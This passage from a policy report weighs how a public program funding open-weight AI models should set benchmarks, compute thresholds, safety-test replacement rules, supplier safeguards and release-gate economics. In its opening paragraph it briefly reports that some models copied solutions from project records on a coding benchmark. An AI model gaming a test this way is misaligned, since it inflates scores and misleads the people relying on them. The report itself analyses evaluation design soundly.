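OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best models' scores on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of tests that rank its own products, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some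 models copied solutions from the projects' records. An agreement that named SWE-bench Pro in February would have needed an amendment before most teams could finish training.

A model's score can also change while the test stays the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models take SWE-bench Verified and changed the limits on how much text they could process, and the models' scores improved significantly. An evaluator should keep a log like the one in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which dates and numbers each version and notes whether the change should affect scores. The evaluator should also retest important models and leave results from older versions out of its main chart, as Epoch AI did.

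*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set of tests can compare models from all periods. The moving target still works because the evaluator runs the current tests on all the models at once. For a fixed target, the agreement can name a reference model along with a score. Suppose the target is to match a reference model that scores 62% on the original test. If that test becomes outdated and the reference model scores 41% on its replacement, the passing score becomes 41% and the payment stays the same.

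The reference model may happen to be unusually good or bad at the new test, so it is safer to average the results of several models. They should all be open-weight, so that the evaluator can keep copies.

### Why computing power is a poor threshold

An agency might exempt models trained with little computing power from safety evaluations, to spare small developers the cost. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a similar threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, during training.

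Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. A testing exemption for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could therefore cover some of the world's most capable models.

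Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. That would help for a while, but if better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every six months, they would cancel out the tenfold reduction in about 20 months, roughly the length of the agreement in the timing example.

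Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to his figures, some of which Radar Digital reports, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different data, but they show that later training can add abilities that the loss does not reflect.

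The agency should therefore evaluate every finished model it funds, however little computing went into it. The agency can still ask for the computing figures, which help it check costs and plan the evaluator's work before training ends.

### Replacing a safety test

The agreement should say which version of the safety tests applies and how the evaluator may replace it:

The evaluator uses version 3 of the safety tests, dated 1 June 2028. Until the final weights arrive, it may replace any test but must publish its reasons. Before replacing a test, it tries the new one on three retrained models that exceeded the limit on the old one. If any of them passes the new test, the evaluator also runs the old one. The developer's payments do not change, and the funder pays for testing beyond the agreed 60 days.

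The trial on known dangerous models makes it harder to weaken a test while claiming to update it. The deadline prevents the evaluator from choosing a test after seeing how the model performs. If the evaluator learns of a new danger after the deadline, it can use the 12 days that the agreement reserves for unlisted dangers.

A new test may still block a model that the old one would have cleared. The team would keep its public money but lose what it hoped to earn from the release. Keeping the old test would protect that income but leave out what attackers had learned since the agreement was signed. The program would do better to warn teams of this risk before they sign and let them try each new version of the test on a model checkpoint, using practice tasks.

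### Losing suppliers

The companies in a program can also fall behind, run out of money or stop bidding. NASA had some of these problems with Commercial Lunar Payload Services, which pays companies fixed prices to carry instruments to the Moon. The program gives them "substantial leeway", according to NASA's *Enabling America on the Space Frontier* (2024). Several companies compete for each delivery, and they carry all the main risks.

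NASA asked companies early on how quickly they could land. According to Kim and Mangiuca, NASA based its schedules on answers that proved far too optimistic, and left too little time for technical problems, staff shortages and the pandemic. Deliveries ran late, and some suppliers had financial difficulties. Because NASA had several suppliers, the program could survive trouble at one of them. An agency that asks AI companies when they could match Kimi should expect similar optimism, because the companies hope to be paid for the attempt.

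NASA then became stricter and added reviews that were not in the original orders, which raised costs. It also ordered delivery of a rover called VIPER more than a year before the rover's main design review. By the time VIPER passed that review, its mass had changed, so NASA had to change the order and pay more. An agency that specifies a model's size or format before it knows what users need may also have to change its order and pay more.

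In the foreword to Kim and Mangiuca's study, Dave Cavossa, who heads the space industry's trade association, complains that some government buyers sign fixed-price contracts but manage them like cost-plus ones. Suppose a milestone pays $25 million and the company expects to spend $22 million reaching it. If officials ask for four extra reviews that cost the company $1 million each, its expected $3 million profit becomes a $1 million loss. Under a cost-plus contract, the agency would pay for the reviews, so it would have some reason to limit them.

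The trade association wants less interference, but NASA's investigators found that too little involvement had contributed to Starliner's failures. A fixed price shouldn't stop an agency from doing a useful review. The agency can write a reasonable number of reviews into the agreement and pay a daily rate for any extra ones.

Kim and Mangiuca warn that a badly designed fixed-price contract can push a company to leave. A large company that has lost money, as Boeing did on Starliner, has good reason to decline the next such contract or ask a much higher price. A small company that loses money may not survive to bid again. The agency should check each team's finances every year and record how many companies bid in each round. Before it invites new bids, it should ask former bidders why they stopped bidding.

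### Whether safety conditions drive developers away

Some developers may stay away because of the safety conditions. Suppose each developer would spend $200 million on a model and could earn $100 million from the agency, but they differ in R, the amount an immediate and unrestricted release would earn them. The 100-day wait costs 16% of R, the board approves four models out of five, and a withheld model is worth a tenth of R to its developer. With these conditions a developer expects to earn

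0.8 × 0.84R + 0.2 × 0.1R, or about 0.69R.

A developer that needs public money to build its model must cover its $100 million share from this income, so it signs only if R is at least about $145 million. Without the conditions, $100 million would be enough. A rich developer that would build the model anyway compares the agency's $100 million with the 0.31R that the conditions cost it, and declines if R is more than about $325 million. The conditions therefore exclude some developers with little to gain from a release and some with a lot to gain.

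They have the strongest effect on developers that expect to fail the evaluation. If a rich developer is 95% sure of approval, it declines only when R exceeds about $510 million. If it thinks it has a 50% chance, it always does better on its own. This keeps some dangerous models out of the program, but their developers can still publish them.

The calculation leaves out the benefit to the developer of having independent test results to show cautious customers. It also leaves out the cost of disclosure, about half a million dollars on a project of this size.

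Direct evidence is scarce because no government seems to have offered developers of open models the same payment with and without a release gate. Most COTS companies voluntarily accepted the space station's rules because they hoped to win delivery contracts, but an open-model program has nothing similar to offer.

One leading developer, Anthropic, has asked for stricter rules. McCandlish said the 10²⁵ threshold might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. But a law would bind those competitors too, unlike a milestone agreement. Anthropic also keeps the weights of its leading models private, so its views are weak evidence of what developers of open models would accept.

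If teams bid their own prices, an agency can learn more by asking each one to state separately how much the wait, the disclosure duties and the risk of refusal add to its price. Teams may exaggerate these costs, but competition limits how much. If the wait is the main cost, the agency can pay for more preparation during training and leave the safety limits unchanged.

### Reviews and an end date

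Before signing the first agreement, while officials have no past work to defend, the agency should decide when to review the program and when to close it. The intervals below are only examples.

| When | What the agency checks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | Whether the tests still distinguish strong models from weak ones | Ask the evaluator to replace worn-out tests |
| Before each team's main training run | Whether the planned model would still add anything to those already public | Continue, or pay the agreed fee to stop |
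| Every year | Bids, prices, teams' finances and reasons for leaving | Invite new teams and change the terms of future agreements |
| Every three years | Whether users have benefited and the safety conditions have held, as judged by an outside body | Continue, redesign or close the program |

Prices in existing agreements should stay the same after these reviews, or developers will add the risk of a cut to their bids. The agency should stop signing new agreements if any of the following happens:

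- For a full year, companies without public money have published open-weight models that meet the program's targets and pass its safety evaluations.
- Two rounds in a row attract fewer than two qualified teams.
- The agency cannot find an evaluator that is both independent and able to test the next models.
- Six years have passed since the first agreement, and Congress has not renewed the program.

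The first of these would be a success, even if the program had little to do with it. Closing the program must not release anyone from the safety conditions. The agency should set aside enough money at the start to pay for the evaluator and the release board until every funded model has had its decision and its year of follow-up. If a model is still withheld at that point, another public body must take over the six-monthly reviews and the power to enforce the developer's promise not to publish.
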